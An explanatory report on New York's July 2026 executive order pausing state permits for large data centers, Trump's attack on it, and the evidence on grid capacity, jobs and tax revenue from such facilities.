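# Trump's July 2026 attack on New York's data center moratorium

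## What did New York pause, and why?

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62, which paused certain state environmental permits for very large data centers. It was the first statewide pause of its kind in the United States. The next day, President Donald Trump called it a "terrible decision" on social media and predicted that the jobs and tax revenue would go elsewhere.

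### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data. The law firm Cuddy & Feder, in *The State Legislature's Pause and Pressure on Data Center Development*, lists the usual contents as servers, storage systems, switches and routers, which support cloud services, online payments, streaming and artificial intelligence. New York already has more than 130 data centers, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The Associated Press article *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Anthony Izaguirre, 2026) has a headline that is true only of the biggest facilities, for which the article notes the state had not so far been a destination.

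AI is the main reason there are so many of the largest data centers, which the industry calls "hyperscale". To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. It then needs many more chips to answer users' requests around the clock. Each chip can draw about a kilowatt, nearly all of which turns into heat that cooling systems must remove, often with water.

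New York's order applies to data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more. A megawatt measures power, the rate at which a facility uses electricity. A data center drawing exactly 50 megawatts all year would use 438,000 megawatt-hours. That equals the consumption of about 42,000 American households, assuming each uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. New York homes tend to use less, about 600 kilowatt-hours a month, so it equals the consumption of about 61,000 of them. No data center runs at full power all year, so a facility right at the threshold would use less than this. Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* estimates that a data center covered by the order typically takes up at least 150,000 square feet, or roughly two and a half American football fields.

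### How the order works

Developers of large data centers may need approval from New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), for example to run banks of backup generators or draw water from a river. Hochul imposed the pause by directing DEC to put these applications on hold, neither granting nor refusing them.

According to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the state paused applications for discretionary approvals to build or expand data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. The pause covers applications that DEC had not declared complete before July 14, as well as any filed after that date.

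The moratorium is based on a facility's capacity, so a developer cannot avoid it by promising to run a 60-megawatt facility at 45 megawatts. Buildings on the same site or adjoining sites count together, so splitting a campus into 40-megawatt blocks should not avoid it either. Developers can avoid it by building a smaller data center, which Davis Polk advised clients to consider.

The pause applies only to discretionary approvals, in which officials use judgment and may refuse or attach conditions. Ministerial approvals, which officials must give to anyone who meets fixed criteria, continue as before. Both Davis Polk and Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, pointed developers toward ministerial approvals, naming registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits for water discharges. It is unclear how many projects of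 50 megawatts could proceed with only these approvals.

Before declaring any application complete, DEC may also require the applicant to state in writing whether the project involves a data center. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026), written for the law firm Anderson Kill, argues that this provision does the most to extend the order's reach, because a developer cannot avoid the moratorium by describing the building as something else.

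While the applications wait, the Department of Public Service (DPS), which works on utility regulation, must prepare a generic environmental impact statement. New York's environmental review law ordinarily has agencies study the effects of one project before they approve it. A generic statement covers a whole class of projects before anyone judges the individual ones. DPS must take public comments and hold a hearing, and the review must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and any disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities. Beveridge & Diamond pointed out in *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* that DEC cannot carry out project-by-project reviews of the data centers on hold in the meantime. The pause lifts when DPS submits the final statement and its formal findings.

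### Is it really a one-year pause?

On the day of the signing, Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported a delay of "up to one year", and most coverage gave some version of that figure. The figure is Hochul's estimate, not a limit in the order. Foley & Lardner found no fixed deadline in the text, and Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* found no hard deadline for finishing the review. Davis Polk told clients that their incomplete applications were on hold "for an indefinite period".

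There is one piece of contrary evidence in an alert by Kosek and Lee, who called the one-year figure a target the day after the signing but also wrote that DPS must submit the final statement within 12 months. The other firms report a 12-month deadline only for a separate DEC study of water withdrawals, so a mix-up between the two seems the most likely explanation. The difference would matter little to a developer, because the pause lasts until DPS submits its work, even if DPS misses a deadline.

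A year also looks tight. Hochul told DPS to work through an existing proceeding on large electricity users. According to Greenberg Traurig, its timetable calls for a technical conference before the end of 2026 and a staff white paper by February 12, 2027. That would leave five months before the order's first anniversary.

### What the order leaves alone, and what else it started

The old rules still apply to applications that DEC declared complete before July 14 and to anything that needs only local approval, such as zoning or a building permit. Permits the state has already issued remain valid. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, a state-backed consortium for academic AI research. Thompson Hine, in *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*, called the order "a pause rather than a prohibition". That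 is a fair description of the text, but for a company choosing between New York and a state with no pause, an open-ended wait may have much the same effect as a refusal.

Hochul used the same order to set several other pieces of work going:

- Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had 60 days to write a Community Investment Framework, a guide for towns negotiating benefits with developers. Its published outline suggests a contribution of $1 million per megawatt, so a data center at the threshold would pay $50 million.
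- DPS had 60 days to form a working group on interconnection, the process of hooking large users up to the grid. The group's subjects include who pays for the upgrades.
- DPS must also consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, into which data centers would pay. The order does not create the fund.
- DEC has 12 months to report on whether its rules for water withdrawals suit users of this size.

### Hochul's reasons and the numbers behind them

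Hochul's main explanation, quoted in MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, was that the spread of data centers could raise utility bills, drain the state's natural resources and leave residents facing uncertainty. The order gives a narrower reason, that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades that very large users need. At a meeting in the state capitol on July 16, covered in WSKG's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026), she added that companies would come to value a state with clear rules and would "come back to New York on our terms." Politics also played a part. Izaguirre noted that Hochul was running for reelection while Democrats were trying to answer voters' anger over utility costs, and that her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, opposed a statewide pause.

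The figures in the order come from the interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked to connect to the power grid. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), the nonprofit that runs the state's bulk electricity grid, keeps the list. According to the order, the queue held nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in May 2026, and more than 8 of those gigawatts had arrived in 2025. The Regional Plan Association reported in *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report* that the queue grew from six large projects with a combined demand of 1,045 megawatts in 2022 to 51 projects with 12,670 megawatts by May 2026.

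Those 51 projects include semiconductor plants, other advanced manufacturing and hydrogen production as well as data centers, according to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026). State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the legislature's own bill on data centers, counted 28 large data centers totaling 9,682 megawatts in a June release, the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In July, Assemblymember Didi Barrett cited NYISO data and said there were at least 30, which together could use as much power as all of New York City. The order's "nearly 12 gigawatts" may therefore include some factories, or the data centers' share may have grown by the time Hochul's staff counted. A safe reading is between 10 and 12 gigawatts. By Gonzalez's count, the average data center in the queue would draw about 346 megawatts, roughly seven times the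 order's threshold.

The queue is also a poor forecast of what will be built. Requesting a connection costs far less than building a data center, and many queued projects are never built. The NYISO Market Monitoring Unit (2026), which reviews the grid operator's markets, found that only about 500 megawatts of large users had entered service in New York over the past decade, most of them cryptocurrency mines. The 12 gigawatts in the queue is about 24 times that amount.

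Far less than 12 gigawatts could still cause trouble. Since 2019, power plants with 4.4 gigawatts of capacity have shut down in New York, while new plants and upgrades have added 2.9 gigawatts. NYISO puts the summer margin, the spare capacity left over under its baseline assumptions, at 417 megawatts in 2026, down from 2,227 megawatts some years earlier. Eight data centers at the 50-megawatt threshold would use up nearly all of that margin, as would little more than one data center of the average size in Gonzalez's count. NYISO studies how such projects would affect the grid, but it does not approve or site them and cannot turn them away. This is a better argument for Hochul's urgency than the headline figure, though it bears more directly on the grid's reliability than on electricity bills.

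### The bill Hochul did not sign

The legislature had acted first, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which Barrett sponsored in the Assembly, on June 4, 2026. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms, in *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, and the news service ION Analytics. TechInformed, in *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*, and the bill tracker PRIA, in its roll call under *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, list the Senate vote as 43 to 17. By either count, the bill passed each house with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

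The bill and the order overlap a good deal but are built differently:

| | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size that triggers the permit pause | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| Approvals on hold | Discretionary DEC permits | Any new DEC permit, certificate, registration or license |
| End of the pause | When DPS submits its final statement and findings | One year after the bill takes effect |
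| Projects that may go ahead | Those with a complete DEC application before July 14, 2026 | Those that start construction by the effective date |
| Statewide study | By DPS, with no fixed deadline | By DEC, within 18 months |
| Benefits for host communities | Guidance for local negotiators | Compulsory funding by large data centers |
| Electricity and water rates | Regulators may consider new rate classes | Separate rate classes for large data centers, in full effect by June 2030 |

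Lawyers generally call the order narrower than the bill, and on the whole it is. The bill would ban new registrations, closing the ministerial route that the order leaves open. Its duties would also apply to smaller data centers and continue after the pause ends. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would require any data center with a peak load of 5 megawatts or more to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040. Builders of data centers that size would have to pay prevailing wages, take on apprentices and use American iron and steel. A company planning a data center of 20 megawatts or more would have to hold and pay for a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC could issue a permit.

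For projects already begun, though, the order can be stricter than the bill. DLA Piper, in *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), pointed out that the order has no exemption for construction under way. A 100-megawatt data center with its foundations poured and one DEC application still incomplete is on hold under the order, while the bill would let it through. If the developer had completed the paperwork but not started building, the order would let the project proceed and the bill would put it on hold. Kosek and Lee read the order as not affecting permit renewals for work in progress, but warned that DEC might interpret it more broadly.

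The exemptions also differ, although DLA Piper describes them as similar. The Senate's printed text exempts manufacturing, as well as research facilities that a public research institution owns or controls. It does not exempt hospitals or private universities.

The bill's pause would last one year, but DEC would have 18 months to finish the study, with at least 120 days of public comment and hearings in five or more regions of the state. DEC could therefore be issuing permits again six months before it had to publish its conclusions. Hochul's order avoids this by tying the end of the pause to the end of the review, so nobody knows when the pause will end.

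Governor Kathy Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. A member of her staff described an executive order as the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued. Foley & Lardner reported that attorneys compared the move to 2024, when she changed New York City's congestion pricing program by executive action. The bill was still pending after she signed the order, and a data center planned at 45 megawatts to avoid the order would be more than twice the size at which the bill's pause begins.

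## What did Trump say, and was his description accurate?

Trump responded on Truth Social, the social network that his media company owns, on July 15, 2026. The financial news service Newsquawk reprinted all of the post, which runs to fewer than 200 words, in *US President Trump says New York should change data center policy immediately*. Besides calling the pause a "terrible decision" and telling New York to change its policy "IMMEDIATELY", Trump made these claims:

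- Hochul had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built", and had done it "for political reasons".
- Data centers are "Money Machines" for the states that host them, and their taxes and jobs amount to "LIQUID GOLD". Whether that is true depends on how many people a finished data center employs and how much tax the state forgives.
- Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona and many other states were now seeking the companies. At least one of the four had doubts of its own. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had recently called for a ban on new AI data centers in rural neighborhoods, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).
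- Data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power", with anything left over going back to the state and the local community.
- Democrats must not cause the United States to lose data centers and AI "to China, and other countries". This sits awkwardly with his prediction that the projects would move to other American states.

### Did Hochul stop "all" data centers?

Hochul terminated no projects. She put some permit applications on hold, and DEC can take them up again once the statewide review ends.

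Trump was also wrong to say "all". The order does not cover data centers below 50 megawatts, or larger ones that had complete DEC applications before July 14 or need only local approval. Reuters' *Trump criticizes New York data center moratorium* (2026), published the same day as the post, described a halt to "large new data centers". Trump omitted "large" and replaced "new" with "being built".

TeraWulf was already building Lake Mariner, a campus on the site of a former coal-fired power plant in Barker, outside Buffalo. Industrial Info Resources' *New York Lawmakers Pass One Year Permitting Ban for New Data Centers* reported in June that two of the buildings were running. Three more, totaling about 362 megawatts, were due to connect to the grid in 2026. The order revokes no permits, so TeraWulf could continue that work if it already had the necessary DEC approvals. But the company also planned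 a data center in Lansing, near Ithaca, and The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported that the moratorium would affect those plans.

Trump's claim comes closest to the truth for very large projects still being planned. The public radio station WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the moratorium would likely halt a 500-megawatt data center in Genesee County, for which the developer, Stream Data Centers, was still seeking approvals. The real estate news service Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued New York's planned data center projects at $10 billion and noted that much of that development was in the early stages. Many of the new projects exceed 100 megawatts, twice the order's threshold. An early-stage project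 is unlikely to have a complete DEC application, so the order probably holds up most of the computing capacity developers hoped to add in New York, even though it spares many individual buildings.

The order does not exempt projects under construction, but whether it can stop them is less certain. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists as an open question whether developers who have already spent heavily, or who hold some approvals, have "vested rights" under New York law, which can protect a project from a later change in the rules. If courts recognized such rights here, the order would stop even less of what was "being built".

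Trump would have been accurate if he had said that Hochul paused state permits for most of the very large data centers still being planned in New York.

### Did she do it "for political reasons"?

There is good evidence that the election mattered. Hochul was on the ballot in November, and Axios called data centers one of the most heated issues of the midterms. Seven in ten Americans opposed having one built near their homes, according to a Gallup poll cited by Combs, in *Trump criticises New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*. (Opposing a data center nearby is not the same as supporting a statewide pause, but few candidates would ignore a number like that.)

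Hochul had also changed her position. Around the time of the legislature's June vote, she was unenthusiastic about statewide restrictions and said permitting should be up to localities, according to Awesome Capital's *NY set to pass one year pause on data* (2026), a blog's copy of a New York Post report. Less than six weeks after the vote, she imposed a statewide pause.

In an August interview for Axios' *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (2026), Hochul maintained that she had not designed her data center policy with politics in mind. But she also said "I want Democrats to win" and told other Democrats to embrace her approach if it helped them. On October 6, four weeks before the election, she promoted the pause at a farm in Dutchess County with Democratic Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Pat Ryan, as *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility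 customers* (2026) reported.

Other evidence suggests that Hochul had reasons besides the election. In January, months before the legislature passed its bill, she proposed that data centers pay their fair share for the power they use, according to her spokeswoman in Newsday, the Long Island newspaper. She told reporters in June that "the status quo can't continue", Newsday reported, but she left open whether she would sign the bill. The grid operator's figures also supported the concern about supply, showing that New York's spare summer capacity was shrinking. The pause also had a political downside, because it angered construction unions, which are often allies of Democrats.

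In June, more than two-thirds of each house voted for a stricter pause than the one Hochul ordered, so she did not invent the issue for her own campaign. But the vote is only limited evidence against an electoral motive, because every seat in the legislature was also up for election in November and legislators had seen the same polls.

Hochul saw an electoral advantage in the pause, and she had worried about the cost of power before she ordered it. The record cannot establish which mattered more to her, or whether she would have signed the same order in a year without an election. Trump's phrase implies that she had no serious reason besides politics, and the evidence does not support that. Voters were angry about their electricity bills, and a governor who responds to that anger has both political and policy reasons for doing so.

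### Where Trump and Hochul agree

Trump's demand that data centers pay for their own water and power is close to the principle behind Hochul's order. Earlier in 2026, according to Bisnow, she told DPS to make data centers pay more for their energy or supply their own. Axios wrote that she and Trump had "aligned" on having companies pay for the energy they demand. Trump also referred to what goes back to the local community, which is similar to the benefits that New York wants towns to negotiate.

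Trump and Hochul differ over timing. Trump wants companies to build now, under conditions they have largely promised to meet. He relies mainly on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment that technology companies made to the White House in March 2026 to provide or pay for their own power. Hochul wants the state to settle the conditions before it lets companies build.

A state has the most leverage over a developer before it grants permits. Once a utility has built new lines and substations for a data center, somebody has to pay for them, and a voluntary pledge gives regulators little to enforce if the company disputes its share. But a developer facing an open-ended wait can take the project to another state, leaving New York with no project to apply its conditions to. The strength of each argument depends on how much New York offers that other states cannot.

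Trump and Hochul may also differ over tax. A week after signing the order, Hochul said "There should not be any tax breaks" for such profitable companies. E&E News' *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers* reported that she meant to include incentives from local development agencies. Trump mentioned "Lower Taxes" in the states that were courting data centers, but did not make clear whose taxes would be lower.

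### Hochul's replies

Hochul replied on X the same day that if data centers were really liquid gold, as Trump had called them, then "New Yorkers deserve more than scraps." She added that the communities powering AI should share in its success, and that this might be "a novel concept in Washington", as quoted in The Next Web's *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (2026).

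She returned to the phrase "liquid gold" on July 16, at a roundtable in the state capitol with elected officials, nonprofit leaders and community members. She said she disagreed with Trump if he thought it described "handing over taxpayer dollars without conditions." "We have a different interpretation of what the benefits can be," she said, according to WSKG. This was a little unfair to Trump, whose post included the condition that companies pay for their own water and power. It was a fairer reply to his praise of data centers as money machines, because he left out what states spend to attract them.

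### Business groups and investors

Most of the business critics argued either that the pause would send investment elsewhere or that it would help China.

The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman made the second. "China is not putting moratoriums on data centers," he wrote, adding that American democracy would be at risk if the United States lost the race for superintelligence. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, summed up the same point as "China wins", according to Fox Business' *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings*. The argument depends on how much of the country's computing capacity New York would have hosted, which neither comment addresses.

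Another hedge fund manager, Dan Loeb, called the order the stupidest decision since the collapse of Amazon's second headquarters in Queens, which the company abandoned in 2019 after local opposition. Loeb warned that billions of dollars and thousands of jobs would go to Republican states, according to 杨's article *特朗普批评纽约暂停AI数据中心审批* on a Chinese financial news site.

Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, was more worried that other states would copy New York. He told Combs that it might start a trend of governors "closing their borders to AI infrastructure", which he considers crucial to economic and national security. His objection holds even though one state's pause is small on a national scale, because it concerns what happens if many states do the same. Long and Webb (2026), in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, reported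 that other AI advocates feared the pause could embolden Democrats across the country.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, offered the most developed alternative. In *New York Chooses Stagnation Over Smart Data Center Policy*, it argued that other states already protect ratepayers without stopping construction, because developers there cover their own costs under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. It cited Louisiana, where it said local businesses had won over $1.6 billion of work from data center projects, which had also pledged more than $1 billion for roads and water systems. These figures come from an industry group and cover money spent or promised, so they do not show what happened to Louisiana's electricity bills, which is the point in dispute. NetChoice's description of the pause as "effectively indefinite" is better supported, because the order sets no end date.

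Groups that have to work with Hochul criticized the moratorium more gently. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, told WAMC that twelve months was "far too long" and would encourage companies to invest elsewhere, but added that it appreciated her approach to energy demand and community impacts and looked forward to working with her. The New York Building Congress, which represents the construction industry, accepted in its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) that the state needed "guardrails" but called a blanket moratorium the wrong tool.

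The Long Island Contractors' Association faced a more immediate loss. Its director, Marc Herbst, told WSKG that "real work disappears for our members", who build the roads and power lines that data centers need. The association hoped for a brief pause, which would only postpone much of the work that a long one could eliminate.

### A split among unions

Construction unions opposed the pause for much the same reason as the contractors. The United Association of Union Plumbers and Pipefitters said it "kills good-paying union jobs". Its president, Mark McManus, told Newsday that Hochul was "taking her ball and going home" instead of setting guardrails.

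Hochul had tried to meet some of their concerns. Her order asks for guidance on prevailing wages, local hiring, apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for everyone on a building site. But construction unions had already rejected a moratorium paired with labor standards in June. In a statement reported by Newsday, Gary LaBarbera, who leads the state Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents 200,000 workers, acknowledged the strong labor standards in the legislature's bill but opposed its one-year moratorium. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers took a similar position nationally. In a memo quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, it urged its members to lobby Congress against bans and for labor standards.

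Workers outside construction often see the matter differently. The same Bloomberg Law article quotes the view that the "unchecked explosion" of AI data centers is a "workers' rights crisis". *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. An electrician may get months of work from a data center, while an office worker may fear losing a job to the software it runs.

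Lynn Brooks, a health insurance claims processor and union steward, expressed that fear at an event Hochul held in August for women whose jobs AI affects. Brooks said AI was a needed tool, but she did not want it to replace her team, which she called a family. The remarks Axios quoted were about AI at work, not the pause. They help explain the split but don't show that her union took a side on Hochul's order.

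### Support from the left

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, whose own bill was stricter, stood beside Hochul at the signing and told Axios she was "really supportive". She had worked with the governor's office on the order because she agreed the state needed to act quickly.

Ocasio-Cortez, who represents parts of the Bronx and Queens, also thanked Hochul. She argued that a moratorium gives lawmakers time to write strong protections and to make sure AI "benefits all of us, not just a powerful few". Her aims go well beyond Hochul's. Earlier in 2026, she and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had proposed a nationwide pause that would end only when Congress passed sweeping AI safety legislation, covering everything from civil rights to consumer protection. Hochul's pause ends with an environmental review of data centers in New York.

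## Would the data centers have brought New York jobs and tax money?

A large data center can take thousands of people to build but only a few hundred, at most, to run. It can also owe a lot of tax, though most states waive much of it to attract the project. Trump's description of data centers as "Money Machines" for the states that host them is therefore more accurate for some places than others. It poorly describes the 500-megawatt project in Genesee County, at least on the terms its developer requested. The order has probably halted that project.

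### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

*Trump calls data center opponents 'backwards and poor'* (Gioino, 2026) describes a $10 billion campus in Lebanon, Indiana, where more than 4,000 people work at the height of construction but only about 300 will stay once the servers are running. In Georgia, Amazon is spending more than $11 billion on data centers in two counties and expects to create at least 550 skilled jobs, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. The Georgia investment comes to about $20 million per permanent job, compared with about $33 million in Indiana.

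Investment per job is far higher in Genesee County, where Stream Data Centers plans to spend $19.4 billion and promises 125 permanent jobs, or one for every $155 million. *Hearing on incentives for massive data center at STAMP shows strong opposition* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the project would also employ 1,200 construction workers over five years. That is 2.4 construction jobs and 0.25 permanent jobs per megawatt.

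If developers built all 9,682 megawatts of large data centers that Senator Gonzalez counted in the interconnection queue, they would create about 2,400 permanent jobs at the same rate. Stream promised about twice as many jobs per megawatt in an earlier, smaller version of its plan, and at that rate the total would be about 4,700. Either total would be less than 0.1% of New York's roughly 10 million jobs.

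The construction work is worth more than it appears from these totals. Stream's construction payroll would be $505 million, and a representative of Carpenters Union Local 277 told the hearing that five years at prevailing wages would make a big difference to members. An electrician who moves from one data center site to the next can make a career out of temporary jobs, as long as companies keep building within reach. This is why the construction unions objected so strongly to a pause that most other workers would hardly notice.

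### Jobs elsewhere in the economy

Data centers also support jobs at other businesses. Economists call jobs at suppliers "indirect" and jobs supported by workers spending their wages "induced". *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains how the standard models estimate both. The models start with a project's budget, assume how much of it goes to local firms, and multiply that amount by the number of jobs each dollar usually supports.

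The resulting totals can be much larger than the number of people on site. The University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government estimated that the state's tax exemption for data centers created 8,505 jobs through construction and 1,641 through operations. The Institute attributed 30 percent of the industry's activity to the exemption, which implies that the whole industry supported about 28,000 jobs through construction and 5,500 through operations across Georgia.

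Such models estimate only gross effects, without accounting for whether the same workers would otherwise have been building something else. For data centers, the results also depend heavily on the assumed local share of spending, because much of the money buys chips and servers made far away.

Another approach is to look at what happened to counties after data centers opened. Yue and Zeng did this in a Georgia Tech study, which they released in July, shortly before Hochul signed her order, and described in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026). They matched the dates when data centers began operating with local economic data, then compared each county before and after its first data center opened with similar counties that had none.

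Employment was about 0.9 percent higher on average in the first three years, and the gain later grew to about 3.5 percent. Wages eventually rose by 5 percent, the number of business establishments by 4.7 percent and household income by 1.9 percent. But nearly all of the gains went to metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. The effects on jobs and wages were negligible in less populous counties.

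Yue and Zeng's explanation is that a city already has the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs, while a rural county has to bring them in. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* adds that rural facilities often have fewer than 100 permanent employees. Unemployment did fall slightly in rural counties, which may still gain tax revenue. The researchers also found higher electricity prices where they could isolate the data centers' effect.

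These results are more favorable to Trump's case than the job counts at individual sites. But counties that attracted more data centers within five years of the first had larger gains, so the long-run employment increase of 3.5 percent partly reflects clusters rather than the effect of a single data center. Companies also tend to choose places that are already doing well, and comparing similar counties may not fully correct for that.

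Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes research in which Dany Bahar and Greg Wright tried to deal with this problem by comparing places where companies built data centers with places where companies announced one and then canceled it. Their data covered about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects. Wages did not change, but employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over the first decade. The industry is small in most counties, so the estimates imply only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical one.

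The two studies are hard to reconcile. Yue and Zeng's long-run average would mean 3,500 more jobs in a county that had 100,000. The results may differ partly because Bahar and Wright counted jobs in the industries closest to data centers, while Yue and Zeng measured total employment, including shops and builders.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that data centers help local economies. It uses the routes of long-distance fiber-optic cables to predict where data centers would go. Companies often laid those cables along old transport routes such as railroads, so a county's place on the network has little to do with how fast its economy was growing recently. The paper finds lasting gains in total employment and the number of businesses, as well as higher wages. The effects on construction were strongest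 in the early years. House prices also rose, which is good for owners and bad for renters.

On balance, this evidence suggests that data centers create jobs beyond their own staff, mostly in and around cities. A project on Long Island or near a large upstate city is therefore a better prospect for New York jobs than one in a rural county. Stream's site is rural but lies between Buffalo and Rochester, so much of the benefit might go to firms in those cities. The state would still gain, but the site's neighbors would have to live with the noise without sharing in that benefit.

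### How data centers produce tax revenue

A data center can owe property tax every year, usually to the county, town and school district. It can also owe sales tax on its equipment, and the state and local governments generally share that revenue. Income tax on wages matters less because data centers have few permanent workers.

The most successful example is Loudoun County, Virginia, where "Money Machines" is a fair description of data centers. The county has the world's largest cluster of them, and they provided nearly half of its property tax revenue, an estimated $663 million in 2022, according to Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?* The county estimated that it collected about $26 from them for every $1 it spent on services for them.

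Few places could raise as much tax from data centers as Loudoun County, Virginia, and New York is especially badly placed to. Loudoun taxes the computers inside the buildings as well as the buildings, while New York's property tax covers land and buildings but not movable equipment such as servers, which make up most of an AI data center's value.

Data centers can generate large property tax revenues even without a cluster like Loudoun's. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the Carl Vinson Institute's work, describes a typical three-building complex near Atlanta worth more than $2 billion. Its property tax bill would be $33.6 million a year. Local governments would waive $5.9 million of that and collect the rest.

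Sales tax could bring in even more, because data centers replace their equipment often. Some computing equipment lasts as little as three years, while batteries and buildings can last more than 20 (Hong, 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*). Hong cited the Tax Foundation's estimate that a $5 billion data center could easily spend over $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment. At Genesee County's combined rate of 8 percent, the tax on $1 billion would be $80 million.

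Nearly three-quarters of states give up tax money through incentives for data centers, and many of these incentives remove sales tax on equipment. To qualify for theirs, Texas requires an investment of at least $200 million, and Virginia requires $150 million and 50 well-paid jobs. New York has no minimum investment. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that Meta would save about $3.3 billion in sales tax on roughly $35 billion of chips for a single campus in Louisiana.

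Tax exemptions for data centers have quickly become more expensive for states, including two of the four that Trump named as eager to take New York's projects. Texas expected its exemption to cost $130 million in 2025, but it cost $1 billion, according to figures from the watchdog group Good Jobs First in Boondoggle's *The cost of state data center handouts*. Arizona's cost rose from $1.4 million in 2020 to $19 million in 2024. In June 2026, Arizona paused new sales tax exemptions for three years, according to *'New York will lead the way'* (Sataua, 2026).

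A data center can enrich a county while costing its state money. Virginia gave up an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025 through its sales tax exemption for data centers, while Loudoun County's property tax revenue grew rapidly. Trump's claim was about states, where the case for a financial benefit is weakest.

### Would the companies have come anyway?

An exemption costs a state the full value of the tax break if the company would have built the data center there anyway, and nothing if it wouldn't have.

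The Carl Vinson Institute estimated that 70 percent of Georgia's data centers would exist without the state's tax exemption. According to state records, the Institute had data on 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption, which was not available for an earlier evaluation in 2022. Georgia gave up $474.2 million in state tax through the exemption in fiscal year 2025. The activity it gained from the exemption brought in $41.5 million in state tax, less than a tenth as much.

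The Institute also estimated that this activity added about $1.26 billion to Georgia's economy, well above the tax revenue the state gave up. Supporters can fairly cite that figure, but it measures income to businesses and workers, and the state can spend only the part it collects in taxes.

Bahar and Wright's results are consistent with the Institute's 70 percent figure. They found that state incentives equaled only about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, where companies chose sites for their power, land and fiber connections. Incentives mattered far more for "colocation" data centers, whose owners rent space to other companies, and equaled 62 percent of investment there.

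But developers often say their projects depend on tax exemptions. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, a speaker for one project told officials that it depended on the state keeping its exemption until 2035, according to Cardinal News' *A data center project in Pittsylvania was approved Monday* (2026). Developers have a reason to say this during a budget fight over the exemption, but it could still be true of a particular project. Georgia's 70 percent may also be too high for New York, where companies might be less willing to build without an exemption.

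On the day she signed the order, Hochul said she would pursue legislation to repeal sales tax exemptions for massive data centers, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). She seems willing to risk companies going elsewhere. If the repeal passed and companies still came, data centers would be much closer to the money machines Trump described.

### A New York example: Stream Data Centers in Genesee County

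Stream wants to build a data center at the Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), an industrial park in the town of Alabama, New York. Stream is an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, according to *Proposed $19.4B NY data center faces hurdles* (Walter-Warner, 2026). Stream's customer is unknown because of a nondisclosure agreement.

Stream asked for $1.43 billion in sales tax relief and about $31 million in mortgage tax relief. The total is $1.46 billion, or $11.7 million for each of the project's 125 permanent jobs. That would cover about 133 years of the average salary, which would be $88,000 a year according to rachbarnhart in *Let's Talk About STAMP*, a newsletter critical of the project.

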